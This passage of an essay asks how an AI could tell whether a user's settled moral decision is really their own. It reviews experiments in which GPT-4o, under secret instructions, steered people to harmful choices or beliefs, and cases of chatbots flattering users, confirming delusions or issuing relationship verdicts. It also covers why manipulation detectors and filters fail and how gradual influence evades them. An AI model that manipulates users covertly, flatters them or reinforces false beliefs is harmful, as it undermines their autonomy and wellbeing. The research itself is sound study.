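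Later studies have mostly found the effect again, but they differ on its size and depth. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish general election to place them in the opposing camp, and participants detected no more than 22 per cent of the changes. Participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017) corrected 61 per cent of 161 altered answers, although 72 per cent of participants missed at least one of three. *Depolarizing American voters* (2020) reported that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

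*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017) also found choice blindness in Argentina, but nobody changed their voting intention. Many people who missed the alterations to their answers were still less confident in the altered ones, perhaps because they had partly registered the change.

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 people, which found that false beliefs about one's own earlier opinions can change those opinions. The change lasted at least a week and was larger when participants had made up arguments for the view they supposedly held.

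This is a problem for an assistant that tests endorsement by asking for reasons. Tomas could probably give fluent reasons whether or not they had persuaded him, and giving them might fix the view more firmly. Asking him to argue the other side could also shift his view. It seems safer to have him state the decision in his own words before the assistant summarises it, since a confident "you've decided that..." works a bit like the Lund clipboard. Similarly, if the assistant's record of what Mara settled five years ago is slightly wrong, she may end up defending the record. But the people in the park had spent only a few minutes on a questionnaire, so their mistakes are weak evidence about someone who has argued over one question for years.

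### Making people settle early

In "Motivated Closing of the Mind" (1996), Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described what they called the *need for closure*, a desire for a firm answer to a question, whatever the answer may be, and a dislike of leaving the question open. They wrote that this need leads people to "seize" on early information that lets them reach an answer, then "freeze" on that answer and resist what comes later.

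Experimenters mostly created the need for closure by making thinking difficult or unpleasant. In a 1983 study by Kruglanski and Tallie Freund, people judged a job candidate from a mixture of good and bad information. Under time pressure, they gave more weight to whatever they heard first. In a later study, students who had just sat a long exam showed the same pattern. In another set of experiments, people discussed a court case with a partner, some of them next to a noisy printer. The noise made people harder to persuade if they had already seen enough to form an opinion, and easier to persuade if they hadn't.

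That result fits Tomas's case well. If he came to the chatbot tired and undecided, he would have been unusually easy to persuade in the first week and unusually hard to persuade by the sixth, even if the quality of the arguments never changed. His resistance to his daughter's objections would then be weak evidence that he had thought carefully. The experiments also give some support to the lawyers who count haste and odd hours as signs of undue influence.

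The need-for-closure experiments don't show that a tired person's decision isn't their own. Noise and fatigue reduce people's ability to think as well as their wish to, so the results may not reflect motivation at all. Kruglanski and Webster replied, fairly convincingly, that the effects shrank when people expected to have to justify their judgments, so those people evidently could think when they had a reason to. But most participants were students judging matters that meant little to them, and most of the experiments predate the practice of registering predictions in advance, so the published results may overstate the support for the theory. Steven Neuberg and colleagues also argued in 1997 that the questionnaire for measuring need for closure mixes at least two different traits, a preference for order and a tendency to decide quickly.

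The finding about justification suggests a simple safeguard. An assistant could tell Tomas, before he makes up his mind, to expect to explain his decision to someone he respects. The warning would have to come that early because, if Strandberg and colleagues are right, explaining a view he already thinks he holds may only entrench it.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined an AI's influence on people's choices. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to financial or emotional decisions, and each person worked through three hypothetical scenarios, such as buying a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each scenario had four options, one designed to be best and the others to be harmful, such as a tracker with a hidden subscription or a way of coping that amounted to self-blame.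 Participants rated the options, talked to the AI for at least ten turns, and then rated them again.

The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in one of three versions. The neutral version tried to help. The second had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option, with points for succeeding. The third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics such as flattery, guilt and false urgency.

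| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Financial: mentioned signs of influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
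| Emotional: mentioned signs of influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

The switching figures are shares of scenarios, three per person, and the figures for mentioning influence are shares of people. The list of tactics did not measurably change how often people switched to a harmful option. Mele's dean had to hire psychologists and brainwashers to change Beth, but in this experiment a secret goal and a scoring rule were enough.

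Few people noticed the manipulation, and between 76 and 87 per cent of those who used a manipulative version called it helpful. Nobody asked them directly whether the AI had an ulterior motive, so more may have suspected one than said so. People noticed less in the emotional scenarios, where the version with tactics relied most on promising good feelings. Some of its replies fitted none of the listed tactics and only reassured users and reinforced what they already thought, much as Tomas's chatbot did every night.

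The neutral group shows why such results are hard to apply to one person. In the financial scenarios, 28.3 per cent of its ratings moved to a harmful option even though the chatbot had no hidden aim. If that is the right baseline, nearly half of the harmful switches in the manipulated groups would have happened anyway, and the data don't show which ones. The results therefore can't show whether the chatbot changed Tomas's mind or he was about to change it himself.

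The researchers in the trial knew which tracker fitted the user's stated needs and budget, so they could count a switch away from it as harm. A test of closure can't be scored this way, because nobody has an answer key for what Mara owes to strangers. The trial also had more ordinary limits. No real money was at stake, and the researchers didn't measure whether the shifts lasted. For good ethical reasons, they excluded people who reported physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to manipulate.

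*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in beliefs rather than choices. In the study, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and talked with it for five to ten exchanges. In some conversations the AI had a hidden harmful aim, for example to encourage risky investments or reliance on AI for emotional support. In others it had a hidden aim that the researchers considered good for the user, and in the rest it had none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

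Ratings changed by about 16 points on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction and includes the conversations without a hidden aim. The median change was near zero. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief, which is a better measure of the manipulation's effect than the average change. A smaller replication with 115 people and a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found changes of almost the same size. Shen and colleagues took no later measurements, so they couldn't tell a real change of mind from brief compliance.

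Their hidden good aims matter because an AI can steer someone secretly even when it steers them towards a healthier belief. Shen and colleagues note that an influence can be good for society but paternalistic towards the individual. A trial that counted only harmful outcomes would miss this kind of influence, which Mara might get from an assistant that disapproved of her decision.

### What the size of a shift can't show

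Experiments on open persuasion make it hard to defend treating a large or lasting change of mind as a warning sign.

The largest experiments are in "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade and prompting it to pack its replies with information made it more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual and using bigger models added little. About a month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained, so one short conversation can influence people for weeks, at least on questions where many of them probably had weak views to begin with. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

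Lasting influence can also be legitimate. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, about 2,200 Americans explained a conspiracy theory they believed to GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. After three rounds, their belief had fallen by about a fifth, or roughly 16 points out of 100, and the reduction was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker found nearly all of a sample of the AI's claims to be true. Although the AI was trying to change people's minds and succeeded, few would call this manipulation, because it gave them reasons and they could check what it told them.

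Costello and a larger team then ran the experiment with GPT-4o arguing either for or against a conspiracy theory, in a 2026 paper reporting that language models "can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies". Belief moved about as far in either direction, and people rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories more favourably than the one that argued against them. Instructing the AI to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to spread false beliefs. This is encouraging, but the instruction works on the content of the replies. Someone looking only at how far people's beliefs moved, or at how much they liked the conversation, couldn't have told the two kinds of conversation apart.

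How far Tomas's view shifted therefore proves little. The conspiracy experiments suggest checking the transcript for false claims, but Chandra and colleagues found that a chatbot can also mislead by choosing which truths to mention.

### Can software read the transcript?

Shen and colleagues applied several existing tools for spotting manipulative or deceptive language to their 1,035 conversations and compared the scores with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness, from 1 to 5, tracked belief change at all, and its correlation of 0.14 is far too weak to show how far any one person's beliefs had moved. The other correlations were all between −0.05 and 0.04.

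The tools may still detect manipulation, since a detector shouldn't necessarily track belief change. A clumsy attempt at manipulation can fail, and a good argument can change someone's beliefs a lot. But to conclude that manipulation produced Tomas's closure, an assistant has to establish both that the chatbot manipulated him and that this changed his mind. Language models that read the conversation and predicted the belief change did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but they were still typically off by around 20 points out of 100. They also predicted only the size of the change, and honest evidence changes beliefs too.

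The most promising result so far concerns warnings. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat interface that tells users when an AI is manipulating them. It labels each suspect reply with a type of pressure, and users can click to see the manipulative words, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve. The researchers tested it on 488 Americans, who all asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw the warnings, which began after the AI's third reply.

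People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points out of 100 towards the AI's aim, about as far as the conspiracy believers moved when an AI gave them good evidence. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, 78 per cent less. They also trusted the AI's intentions less, rating them 3.5 on a seven-point scale, against 5.0 in the unwarned group. But fewer than one in twenty of their messages challenged the AI's motives, and about 40 per cent offered no resistance.

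However, the interface only displayed the tactic and hidden incentive that the AI had chosen before writing each reply, rather than detecting them. Tomas's assistant would have no such record to read. Smith and colleagues also tried the harder task of having a language model infer the tactics and incentives from the conversation alone, but they gave up on it. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement with each other ranged from 0.35 to 0.49, and the model's agreement with them ranged from 0.01 to 0.11.

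Those figures measure agreement, so they don't show how many honest replies the model would flag or how many manipulative ones it would miss. The low agreement between the two researchers is perhaps the more serious problem, because a detector can't have a meaningful error rate if people don't agree on what counts as an error. Human readers seem to do better with whole conversations. In a check on 17 of Shen and colleagues' conversations, two trained readers agreed quite closely about how far the AI was pursuing a hidden aim (0.80 on a similar scale), but much less about which tactic it was using in a given reply (0.47). The sample is tiny, though, and those AIs had a definite aim to find, whereas Tomas's chatbot may just have been following his lead.

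Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many people if manipulation were uncommon among those who ask for closure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that manipulation lies behind 50 of every 1,000 requests, and that a detector catches 40 of those but also flags 10 per cent of the other 950. It would flag 135 requests, 95 of which involved no manipulation. Estimating how common manipulation really is would require records of actual use, because experiments of this kind cannot measure it.

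False alarms could do damage, because a warning may work whether or not it is true. Everyone who saw a warning in the DISARM trial was talking to an AI that was trying to manipulate them. No group got the same warnings about an honest adviser, so we can't tell whether the interface helped people recognise manipulation or simply made them distrust whatever they were hearing. If the effect came mainly from distrust, an assistant that wrongly warned Mara about the philosophers she had read with an AI's help might shake a well-founded conviction just as easily.

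### Confidence and closure

These AI experiments measured choices, beliefs and confidence. Participants were not asked whether they wanted to stop thinking about a question, and they had no way to tell the AI never to raise it again. We can therefore only guess whether an adviser that can shift a belief by 15 points can also get someone to close the question, and whether warnings would prevent it.

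Confidence is the closest thing to closure that the researchers measured. In the DISARM trial, it rose by about 11 points out of 100 in both groups. The warnings kept people from moving very far towards the AI's aim, but people still became surer of whatever they ended up believing. In Argentina, many people were less confident in answers that someone had secretly altered. Low confidence might therefore be a reason to look more closely at a decision, but high confidence can't show that the decision is the person's own.

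The conversations in these trials were also far shorter than Tomas's. Smith and colleagues' whole study took half an hour, on topics that participants had been relatively unsure about, whereas Tomas had six weeks on a question that may have bothered him for years. Longer studies would run into an ethical difficulty, because researchers who manipulate people have to tell them so afterwards, as all three teams did, and telling them may undo the closure that the researchers want to observe.

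But the disclosure could also be used as a test. After Smith and colleagues told participants about the hidden aim, both groups rated the AI's advice lower, and on several measures ratings fell further among people who had seen no warnings. This is close to Christman's question of whether someone would reject an attitude after learning how they acquired it, except that participants re-rated the advice and not the belief it had given them. An experimenter could let people close a question after talking to either a flattering AI or an honest one, show them how the AI had behaved, and ask whether they still wanted the question closed. If people who had talked to the honest AI mostly kept it closed and the others mostly reopened it, an assistant would have some reason to ask Tomas the same thing.

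## What records of real AI use show

Records of real use can show what people ask an AI to decide for them when their own marriages or savings are at stake. Persuasion trials are less suited to this because researchers pick the topics that participants discuss. However, the records lack a comparison group, since no one assigned some of the users to an honest chatbot.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

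### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince them that the land is only scrub, which distorts their beliefs. It might press them, without their noticing, to put economic needs above the forest they care about, which distorts their value judgment. Or it might write a public comment for them that they send because they are short of time, even though it doesn't express their view.

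This definition doesn't specify which values are good. The researchers hold that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgment for theirs risks disempowering them, even when the aim is to help. They also accept that adults can choose to defer to someone else without being disempowered.

A person's own values are rarely clear from a transcript, however, so the study mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation is of a kind that could lead to distortion. For value judgments, it looked at how far the user handed moral questions over to the AI. One Claude model discarded conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, leaving about 7 per cent of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from none to severe on all three distortions. It also rated four "amplifying factors"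 that might make distortions more likely. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates for severe cases.

| | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, across several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
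| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of who they are depends on the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority | The user submits to the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |

Mild potential for each kind of distortion was much more common, appearing in 1 in 70 to 1 in 50 conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

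Distortion was more common where the amplifying factors were stronger. The link is plausible, but the same model rated both from the same transcript, so part of the link may come from how that model rates conversations with distressed users.

### Asking for a verdict

In the main sample, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group. The researchers worked from these summaries without reading the chats. The phrases in the summaries illustrate what people wrote and aren't exact quotations.

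Some of the groups are close to closure. In one, users asked questions like "am I wrong?" and "does he love me?" about their partners dozens or hundreds of times in a single conversation. Claude called the partners toxic or manipulative and told users to leave or block them. Users accepted this without reasoning about it themselves, and some ended relationships as a result. In a group about marriages, some users said they could no longer think for themselves. In one about families, users told Claude it was "better at the moral math". Others promised to carry out whatever it decided.

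These people also want a question settled, but they leave the answer to the AI, while Mara and Tomas each bring an answer and ask the assistant to act on it. Walsh's point about people who can justify a choice only by citing someone else's conclusions applies more clearly to a woman who leaves her husband because Claude said she must than to either of them. But she may have known for years that she would leave and only wanted to hear somebody say it, and the summary of her conversation would probably look the same either way.

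Anthropic stresses that users weren't passively manipulated. They asked for these verdicts, and Claude gave them when it could have helped users work out what they valued. The records support this, since users rarely pushed back. But a person who asks for a verdict hasn't agreed to a careless one, and Claude had heard only one partner's account of the marriage.

Other users had the opposite problem. They asked the same question over and over, about their health, a relationship or a moral or religious doubt, even though the answers were consistent. They promised to stop and then asked again. Claude often pointed out the pattern, and users often admitted that they couldn't help it. Someone like this might have an excellent reason to tell an assistant not to discuss the subject again, which Holton would call a resolution. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026)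 similarly suggests that a chatbot could refuse reassurance to people with obsessive–compulsive disorder at points agreed in advance. For some people the symptom is being unable to stop, so it would be wrong to treat every request for closure as a symptom.

### What users thought of these conversations

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues used the same scale to rate the potential for distortion in more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. About 80 per cent of the conversations got a thumbs up, and the share was higher than average among those with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion.

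The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened. Some users regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me", and gave lower ratings than average. Others had adopted false beliefs, and some of these had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. Most of this group kept believing, and their ratings stayed above average.

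The study counted an action as distorted only if the user expressed regret or resentment, or recognised that it didn't reflect their own judgment. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this helps explain the low ratings. The study would not have counted people who acted on Claude's advice and were happy with the result, whether or not the advice had served them well. The data therefore don't quite support the conclusion that people enjoy being told what to do until they act on it.

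High ratings for such conversations could affect training. Carroll and colleagues suspected that chatbots learn to flatter because training rewards them for winning people over. To test a related idea, the researchers used a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, kept the 360 most likely to get one, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. This did little to change how common disempowering replies were. So the preference model didn't simply reproduce users' taste for such replies, but it didn't correct for it either.

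In the feedback data, moderate and severe potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about that time, but their release alone doesn't explain why the increase continued for several months. Personal topics also became more common, but the rates rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving feedback. The researchers couldn't tell which, and their records don't cover models released since.

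### Why the study could miss Tomas

The paper's appendices contain the classifier's full instructions, which are not designed to detect cases like Tomas's. Under these instructions, merely validating a value judgment that the user has already expressed does not count as distortion. A chatbot that praised Tomas every night for his view of giving could therefore get a clean rating for value judgments. It would get a worse rating for beliefs if it told him that no serious philosopher disagreed.

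The instructions also treat abstract philosophical discussion as low-stakes and a financial decision involving more than a fifth of someone's assets as high-stakes. The study rated each conversation separately, so forty evenings of moral philosophy might each look harmless, and only the evening when Tomas brought up the trust would stand out.

The classifier counted a value judgment as actually distorted only if the user had taken on a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. It treated feeling clarity or relief, or saying "I've decided" rather than "you convinced me", as a sign of genuine development. This is close to a hierarchical test and has the same weakness, since Tomas feels relieved and says he has decided.

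The classifier detected no case of this kind in the main sample, but Sharma and colleagues warn that this doesn't show there were none. They had also found no clear example on which to check this part of the classifier, so nobody knows whether it would recognise one. There is a reason for their strict rule, since a looser one would have counted many people who talked through a hard question with Claude and came away knowing their own minds better.

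The other ratings are more reliable but still rough. One person labelled 50 conversations from the feedback data by hand, and the classifier's rating matched theirs exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time. Errors of one level matter when severe cases are rare. Moderate potential for distorted value judgments was about ten times as common as severe potential, so if roughly one in ten moderate conversations were wrongly rated severe, that would account for every severe case. The classifier also flagged some conversations for treating the AI as an authority when users had actually made Claude call *them* "Master". The researchers say that the rates aren't precise estimates.

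### Fixed beliefs after long chatbot use

Clinicians see far fewer people than Anthropic does, but can learn much more about each one. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In the paper's chat excerpts, a chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. The excerpts are good evidence of what the chatbot told him, but a substance had induced the episode, so the case can't show how much difference the chatbot made.

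*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) draws on the logs of 19 people, mostly recruited because they said using a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion, so their sample can show what such conversations are like, but not how many users have them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of this kind to model how a user and a chatbot may strengthen each other's false beliefs, with influence that builds up and fades over time.

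Morrin and colleagues, most of whom work in psychiatry, describe cases of varying severity. In the worst, people develop fixed false beliefs, or become more convinced of ones they already held, during long conversations with a chatbot. These beliefs are often about the chatbot itself. Hallucinations and disordered thought have been uncommon. Many of these people already had unstable moods, slept badly, were isolated or were prone to psychosis. Morrin and colleagues presume that such cases are rare, but they know of no population study that would confirm this.

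Tomas resembles the milder cases, in which people gradually grow surer of ideas they rehearse with a chatbot and sometimes feel that something has been revealed to them. He isn't deluded, and his view about strangers isn't the kind of belief a psychiatrist could show to be false. Morrin and colleagues say that in the milder cases, relatives or coworkers are often the first to notice the change. They add that these experiences, which Mara might also have had while reading philosophy, needn't be unhealthy and can renew someone's curiosity.

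Explanations for these cases are still hypotheses. Morrin and colleagues propose that a chatbot's memory, warmth and readiness to agree increase the weight users give to its statements, and that people with raised dopamine activity may be more susceptible. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, suggest that mirroring a user's language, personalising content and flattering may combine to build a delusion. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, put more emphasis on how the user's own vulnerabilities interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. These accounts are plausible, and Chandra and colleagues' model shows that flattery could have such an effect in principle. But Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, call "AI-induced psychosis" a working construct,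 not an established clinical condition. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on the subject, six of them conceptual. The seventh tested chatbots on simulated users and found the chatbots especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only hinted at.

Heavy chatbot use may also be an early symptom rather than a cause, because someone whose world is starting to feel strange and threatening may turn to a chatbot for reassurance. Morrin and colleagues think the AI is usually one contributing factor among several. They advise clinicians to talk to people who know the patient and to establish whether the beliefs or the heavy use came first. They also advise recording what happens if the patient stops using the chatbot for a while, because patients sometimes become less convinced of their beliefs when they do.

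A break of this kind might work for closure too. We would learn little about Tomas by waiting a year if the chatbot kept praising him. A month without the chatbot would remove the influence we are worried about, and nobody would have to argue with him about strangers. If his certainty faded, that would be a good reason to delay the trust. If it lasted, the cause might be the arguments or the lasting effect of the earlier praise.

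### What a historical test would still need

A full transcript of the six weeks would answer some of Christman's and Mele's questions. It would show whether Tomas had asked for praise, which objections he heard, and whether he or the chatbot first suggested the trust. Anthropic's study used less information, because it looked at single conversations and never linked them to a person.

Chat logs can also help test whether the chatbot would have praised the opposite view. *DelusionEval* (2026) gives current chatbots real conversations from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and checks the replies for behaviours associated with such spirals. It found that the chatbots still show these behaviours. Someone could do the same with Tomas's conversations, stopping in the fourth week and adding a message in which he decides that his children come first after all. If the chatbot called that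 brave too, he would have something concrete to react to, provided the company still runs the version he used.

The transcript covers only part of Tomas's history. It begins with his first message, so it may not show what he thought about strangers before then, or whether he had felt guilty for twenty years. It also doesn't show what his daughter said over lunch, whether he could still change his mind if he had reason to, or how he would feel in five years with the money gone. Most importantly, replaying the conversation shows what the chatbot would have said to a different Tomas, but not what the real Tomas would have come to believe without the chatbot. His daughter may have a fair idea of that, but the assistant can't ask her unless he agrees.

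## Which criteria an AI could use, and what it should do with the result

An assistant that receives Tomas's request has his message, his answers to its questions and, if he shares it, a transcript. These aren't enough to establish whether the decision is his own in Frankfurt's sense or in Mele's. The assistant could still look for signs that tend to accompany autonomy and are easier to check. Philosophers, courts and experimenters together suggest seven.

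### Seven signs to look for

| Sign | What its absence may reveal | Evidence an AI could have |
|---|---|---|
| The person still endorses the decision after learning how others influenced them | Influence that worked only because it was hidden | A transcript, a replay with the opposite view, the person's reaction |
| They have met the strongest opposing case | One-sided argument | Their own account of the other side |
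| They affirm the decision over time and in different company | A mood, or pressure from one setting | Dates of messages, and what they report telling friends |
| No one threatens them for reopening it | Coercion | What they say would happen if they changed their mind |
| No influencer gains from it | A swindle | Who receives the money, and who suggested it |
| They would probably have reached it without the influence | Influence that made the difference | Old messages or diaries, but mostly guesswork |
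| They have left a way to reopen it | A mistake that no one could correct | The terms of the trust |

Disclosure suits someone like Tomas, who has a false belief about why the chatbot praised him. But a hostile account can make almost any history sound bad. Suppose Mara first took her view seriously because she admired a lecturer and wanted his approval. If an assistant told her so and she wavered, that would show that debunking is unpleasant, but not that her decision was never hers. A clever manipulator can also weaken disclosure in advance by warning Tomas that envious people will one day say he fell for flattery.

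To keep the test procedural, the assistant shouldn't pick the strongest opposing case itself. It could ask Tomas to state that case in words his daughter would accept as fair. Articulate people will do better at this than others, whether or not the decision is their own. A manipulator can also coach him to pass, since a person can recite an objection fairly without ever having worried about it.

Checking whether someone affirms a view over time is a good way to catch views that come from a passing mood. Tomas has affirmed his view about forty times, but always to the same chatbot, so in his case it matters more whether he affirms it to different people than whether he affirms it over time. An assistant sees only what he types, so it has to rely on his account of what he tells his friends. Repetition can also harden a view. Someone who has announced a conviction at dinner, at church and at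 work may keep to it because retracting it three times would be humiliating. If Dai is right that morality is partly a status game, each new audience adds to the pressure not to retract.

"What would happen if you changed your mind?" is a better way to ask about threats than "Is anyone threatening you?", because a frightened person can answer it without accusing anybody. It can still miss a lot. The answer is useless if Tomas's brother is reading over his shoulder, and in a close congregation where a doubter would lose everyone she loves, there may never have been a threat.

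Checking whether someone else gains from a decision will catch some swindlers, but it also flags honest influence, such as that of a church that gains a sincere convert. It misses people who influence others without wanting anything for themselves, and those whose gain isn't documented, such as a company that profits from keeping Tomas talking. A swindler can also hide a gain by routing the money through a charity.

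The hardest criterion to check is whether the person would have decided the same way without the influence. It also isn't very informative, since Mara would probably fail it too. A better test is what the person would have concluded if the influence had been honest, for example if Tomas had spent the six weeks with an AI that set out both sides. But nobody can rerun those weeks, and a manipulator can pass the test by choosing people who already lean toward the conclusion the manipulator wants.

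Whether the decision can be reopened is the easiest sign to check, because the assistant can read the terms of the trust. It shows little about whose decision this is, since Mara has deliberately left herself no way back and a manipulated person may have kept one by accident. It does show how much damage a wrong verdict would do, though the wording can mislead, for instance if Tomas may revoke the trust only with the consent of the people who talked him into it.

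Apart from the terms of the trust, nearly all this evidence comes from Tomas. If he is wrong about why he changed his mind, that one error will make several of the signs misleading.

### A model of the uncompromised person

Dai considered a more automatic approach in his 2021 exchange with Christiano. Christiano had imagined that people's AI systems would screen their messages and warn them about each one's intended effect. Dai asked how such a system could tell an ordinary conversation about morality from one in which somebody's AI was patiently converting Christiano to an ideology. He suggested one possible filter, which would model the range of things an uncompromised Dai would say. If he sent Christiano something outside that range, or near its edge, Christiano's AI would flag it as a possible sign that someone had manipulated Dai and was using him to reach Christiano.

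Dai guessed that Christiano had this in mind, but objected that people also change their minds naturally, so the model has to predict that as well. He imagined wanting to tell Christiano about a new view and his own AI warning him that doing so would raise his risk of being blocked. Moral progress would then depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. If the early filters were bad, people might never improve them together, because nobody could tell a sincere proposal from an attack.

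If an assistant used such a filter on its own user, it would compare Tomas's request with what he would have said two months ago, and flag it. It would also flag Mara's if its model of her dated from before she read philosophy. Updating the model as she changed would help Mara, but with the same updating, the filter might never flag Tomas's request, because each of his forty evenings would differ only slightly from the one before. Anyone who knew how the filter worked could evade it by manipulating the user gradually.

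Christiano replied that he would rather look at the effects of a message than guess whether its sender was compromised. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one, so an equally capable defender would notice after a while that the errors all pushed in one direction. That seems right when there are errors to find. But Dai worried about philosophical mistakes that neither the person nor their AI can detect. Good arguments for a true conclusion also push in one direction, and Christiano accepted that a defender might be unable to tell such arguments from manipulation when the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't.

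### Whether the person could steer the change

Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI may alter people's values, is less concerned with how far someone's values have moved than with who directed the change. Ammann calls a value change legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the new value is, and gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that jazz has something he can't yet hear, and goes to concerts until he can. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches jazz videos that a recommendation algorithm keeps supplying, and becomes obsessed within weeks.

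Ammann proposes that the difference lies in how much each person determined the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any point, while the cult's methods undermined Elsa's ability to stop. Finley is a mixed case. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley was passive, and the platform's commercial interests shaped what it offered. Ammann presents this as a starting point and allows that legitimacy may come in degrees.

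Tomas is closer to Finley than to Elsa. He came back every evening by choice and could have asked for the case against his view. An assistant could ask him whether he ever tried to slow down and, if so, how the chatbot responded. A reply such as "it said I was losing my nerve" would be relevant.

The criterion is harder to apply to the decision to stop. Closing a question means giving up some of one's ability to redirect the process, so a strict reader could find every closure illegitimate, including Mara's. A reader of Ammann's work compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous, and argued that a person might endorse such a change even though they couldn't correct its course. Ammann saw the appeal of this argument but was wary of weakening the criterion, even if keeping it strict meant forgoing some good changes. For closure, it seems more sensible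 to ask whether the person could steer the process up to the moment of deciding, a test Mara easily passes. What they give up afterwards can be treated separately, as a question of how reversible the decision is.

Ammann also considers it a harm to obstruct legitimate change. An AI that serves a fixed list of someone's values narrows what they notice, so they have fewer chances to discover that the list was incomplete. If Mara's assistant stored "strangers before family: settled" and chose her reading accordingly, it could narrow what she notices without mentioning the subject.

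*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats part of this problem as open: how an AI should assist someone whose preferences are changing by drift, by choice or through a transformative experience. A designer can assume that people whose preferences change are just learning what they wanted all along, but that assumption leaves out these other kinds of change.

### Earlier values or present ones

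When a user's present values conflict with earlier ones, an adviser has to decide which to serve. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. Lang imagines a personalised adviser that keeps one model of the user as they are and another of the person they would like to be, and gives advice to bring the two closer together. Suppose it reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, and she says they aren't hers. The models may have been wrong, her values may have changed, or she may be disowning a value she still holds because she finds it hard to live by.

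An adviser that "drops anchor" keeps to the values the user started with and risks the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues described. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever the user says now and may indulge every weak moment. Lang recommends *co-reasoning*, in which user and adviser owe each other reasons. The adviser doesn't veto anything, but it won't revise its picture of the user without support, and it asks for more support when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained. The user has to justify only the claim that their values have changed, not the new values themselves.

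This is close to a procedural test, and it gives plausible results. Mara's change was slow and she can explain it, while Tomas's was fast and large. But Lang concedes that people who explain why they dropped an old view may well defend the new one, and then the adviser has to listen to a moral argument without judging its merits.

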